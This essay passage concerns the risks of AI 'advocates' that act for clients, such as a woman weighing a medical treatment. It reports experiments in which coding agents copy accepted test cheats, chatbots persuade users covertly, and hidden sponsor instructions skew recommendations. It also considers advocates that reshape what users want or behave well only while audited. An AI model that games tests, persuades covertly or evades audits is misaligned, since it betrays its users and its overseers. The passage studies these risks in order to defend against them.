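Catching the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

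In another experiment, Vaid planted a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but on a second problem every agent followed the rule.

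Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. The experiments are indirect evidence about advocates, because every task was a programming problem and the agents had no clients. But something similar could happen with advocates. Suppose they share a file of past estimates, and one of them copied the system's figure for the unnamed effect to save the effort of working it out. If the file marks that estimate as accepted, others may start copying too, and hundreds of clients would lose their independent opinion even though nobody had attacked their advocates.

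### Reshaping the client

An advocate can win consent to a treatment by changing what its client wants, without misdescribing the treatment. Suppose the woman talks to hers every day for five years, and it gradually leads her to care less about her family. It could then tell her truthfully that she would probably welcome the unnamed effect. This might happen without the developer intending it. Lange cites research suggesting that training systems to maximise engagement gives them an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

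The best evidence on slow persuasion is reassuring up to a point. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the participants into groups. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally over the next eight weeks. The other groups used an unaltered chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

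The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (uncertainty range −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the one open conversation.

The chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics. This rarity only partly explains why covert persuasion was weaker than open persuasion. On a broader scale of attitudes, Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who did receive a covert argument was only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably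 much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

So a company that adds one hidden instruction to a general chatbot shouldn't expect to change many minds in two months. It might also lose customers, because people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The woman's relationship with her advocate is very different, because she hired it to discuss the treatment. They will talk about it openly and at length, so the advocate doesn't need to wait for a chance to bring it up. That makes her more like the people who had the open conversation. The chatbot persuaded many of them, even though they could easily tell it was trying to. The experiment also didn't test years of influence, or a model that a developer had trained to persuade rather than merely instructed to. And it measured opinions about a policy, which may be easier or harder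 to change than how much someone cares about her children.

### Who pays and who controls the machine

If the woman pays for the advocate herself, its developer doesn't need money from advertisers. This addresses the best-documented route to capture, and OpenAI's ad-free subscriptions are a partial example. But people who can't afford the fee will get the version that advertisers pay for. A developer that relies on subscriptions also has a reason to make its clients dependent, so an advocate may still slowly reshape the clients who pay for it.

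A public fund could pay for everyone's advocate, but it would also make it easier for the state to influence them. A government that paid for both pensions and advocates would save money each time a sixty-year-old patient turned down twenty more years of life. The fund should therefore be separate from any body that gains or loses by the client's decision, and it should pay the advocate the same amount whatever she decides.

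She could also run the advocate on her own computer, or on a private server she alone controls. Nobody else could then change its instructions overnight or insert a line about partner clinics. In the flight experiments, the sponsorship came from hidden instructions, and on her own machine she would write the instructions herself. Running the advocate herself wouldn't remove any flaw that training had put into the model, though, and she couldn't find such a flaw by inspecting the model. Kapoor and colleagues expected in 2025 that sufficiently capable models would be too demanding to run on personal devices for some time, so most people would have to rent computing power.

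Asking for a neutral comparison table is an easy defence for clients and needs no new institution. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. When the user asked for a table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the ten models and from 53.0% to zero among OpenAI's two. A table works well for flights because prices are numbers the user can compare. The woman could also ask her advocate for a table, with rows for years of life, reversibility and cost. But the row for the unnamed effect, which she most needs to check, would contain only the advocate's own estimate.

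### Public models, common standards and open markets

Kapoor and colleagues propose three interventions that no client could arrange alone. One is for liberal democracies to fund public access to capable models that platform companies don't own, along with affordable computing power to run them. This access would protect people if the company behind their advocate changed its strategy, but it would do less to protect them from the government that supplies the model.

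They also want common technical standards. Each agent would carry credentials showing what model it runs on, what it can do and who is responsible for it, and perhaps certifying its duty to its client. Independent clearinghouses would check dealings between agents for fraud, collusion and manipulation, much as payment networks check card transactions. The credentials look like the best available protection against shared origin, since the woman could refuse an advocate built on the same model as the system. A clearinghouse might catch a hidden command in the system's messages, but it couldn't tell whether a persuasive claim about the unnamed effect was true.

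The remaining intervention is market regulation. Regulators would stop platforms from blocking people's agents and let users take their data to a competitor. This keeps alternatives available, although it doesn't make any particular advocate loyal. Kapoor and colleagues concede that earlier attempts to decentralise digital technology have often failed.

### Audits that don't need the right answer

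Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot says, so outsiders can look for it. They suggest that auditors send the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes in the answers. This could expose a new instruction from a developer or a ministry, even if the company announced nothing.

Nobody knows the right answer for the treatment offer, but auditors can partly avoid this problem by changing only who benefits. They could give the advocate the same patient and treatment twice, once naming its developer's business partner as the seller and once naming an unrelated seller. If the advocate's estimate of the chance that the patient will welcome the effect rises from 80% to 92% when the partner is selling, something is wrong, whatever the true figure is. Wu and colleagues similarly chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so that a model's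 bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

This kind of audit can't detect a bias that is the same in both versions, such as a general readiness to trust superintelligent systems. An advocate that recognised the test could also behave well only until it ended. Auditors also have to pose as many kinds of client. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight 74% of the time to users who seemed well off and 27% of the time to those who seemed poor, so an auditor who posed only as a poor traveller would have missed most of the problem.

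Auditors can also make more ordinary mistakes. Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight experiment from its published description and found that models hid a sponsorship in 3% of cases, compared with about 96% in the original. The AI judge had read the models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and counted those mentions as telling the user. An auditor who made the same mistake would have certified the models as honest.

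### Switching, waiting and refusing

A right to switch advocates helps against every route to capture, provided that the client notices a problem and has a better advocate to switch to. Switching is also hard because an advocate that has known her for years gives better service than a newcomer, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want users to be able to take their data with them. The old advocate's notes might carry its bias to the new one, but Vaid's results are somewhat encouraging. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the old agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

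Waiting periods are supposed to let persuasion wear off. The woman's written mandate gave her 30 days, and two experiments suggest this might not be enough. Velez and colleagues also had people discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later, though both estimates are imprecise. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored and let them reconsider whether to keep their choice or take a dollar instead. Among participants a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points.

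A month of waiting is more useful if she uses it, for example, to consult a different advocate or talk to earlier patients whom the system didn't select.

Making refusal the default protects her from an advocate captured by someone who wants her consent. It doesn't protect her from one captured by someone who wants her to refuse, such as the ministry with the pension bill or a rival seller. It also doesn't help if the advocate has changed what she wants, because she will then sincerely consent.

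### Can anyone be trusted to supply loyalty?

One objection to Greenblatt's proposal to give everyone a loyal AI representative is that whoever trained the representatives and paid to run them could change whom they were loyal to. A scheme meant to protect ordinary people from the powerful would then give the powerful a single system to take over. They wouldn't have to do it openly. A rule that representatives must put the law first would sound reasonable to most voters, and the government could later change the law.

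States pay lawyers to defend people the state is prosecuting, and many of those lawyers defend their clients well, so an advocate can serve a client even when the client's opponent pays. But a government that wanted to turn thousands of public defenders against their clients would have to win over or replace many people, some of whom would talk to journalists. If everyone's AI advocate ran on the same model, a small team could turn them all against their users with one update.

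A better safeguard is to take away the supplier's power to impose updates. If each client holds her own copy, and no change takes effect until she accepts it, the supplier can't alter everyone's advocate at once. She could wait until auditors have compared the new version with the old. But her copy would slowly become outdated, and a system built in 2035 might easily exploit an advocate from 2030. She would have to update eventually, and would then depend on the auditors.

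The supplier's power could also be split, with one body training the models, another paying for them and a third testing them. Several developers could compete, so that no single edit reached everyone. The objection seems decisive against one supplier that controls the whole scheme, but it is weaker against several. If they all build on the same underlying model, however, whoever controls that model is in effect the single supplier, and the objection regains its force.

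### Three advocates instead of one

The woman could hire three advocates and compare their advice. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being captured by someone who wants her to accept. For simplicity, assume that a captured advocate approves every bad proposal and a loyal one always objects to it. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least two are captured is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

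If a person hires three advocates and each independently has a 10% chance of being captured, the chance that all three are captured is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if the only danger is one shared flaw that captures all of them together, that chance is 10%, and paying for the two extra advocates adds no protection.

She also has to choose a rule for combining their advice. If any one of them can veto a proposal, a bad one gets through only when all three are captured. But loyal advocates make mistakes too. If each wrongly objects to 5% of good proposals, and their mistakes are independent, the veto rule blocks 14% of good proposals (1 − 0.95³).

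| Rule | Chance that captors control the result: independent risks | Half of each advocate's risk is shared | All of it is shared | Good proposals blocked by loyal advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate decides | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Any one can veto | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% | 14% |

Once half the risk is shared, the veto is barely safer than a majority vote, and it still blocks about 20 times as many good proposals. So choosing advocates with different weaknesses protects her more than a stricter rule would. They should come from different developers, run on different models and have different sources of income. They should also give their opinions before seeing each other's, so that one advocate's errors can't spread to the others.

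Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on what she is deciding. Suppose the advocates consider 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad, and all the risks are independent. On average, a majority vote would let through 0.28 bad proposals and block about 7 good ones, while a veto would let through 0.01 bad proposals and block about 141 good ones. That is far too many good proposals to block if she is deciding on a change of blood-pressure tablets, which she can reverse next week, but the added protection may justify it if the change is a permanent one to her mind.

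The veto also helps anyone who wants her to refuse, because they need to capture only one advocate. If each of the three advocates has an independent 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 27%.

For the treatment offer, she may be closer to the column in which all the risk is shared than she would like. Even if she hires three advocates with nothing else in common, all three will depend on the system for their information about the unnamed effect. If that information is false in a way none of them can detect, they will all reach the same wrong conclusion, even if nobody has captured any of them.
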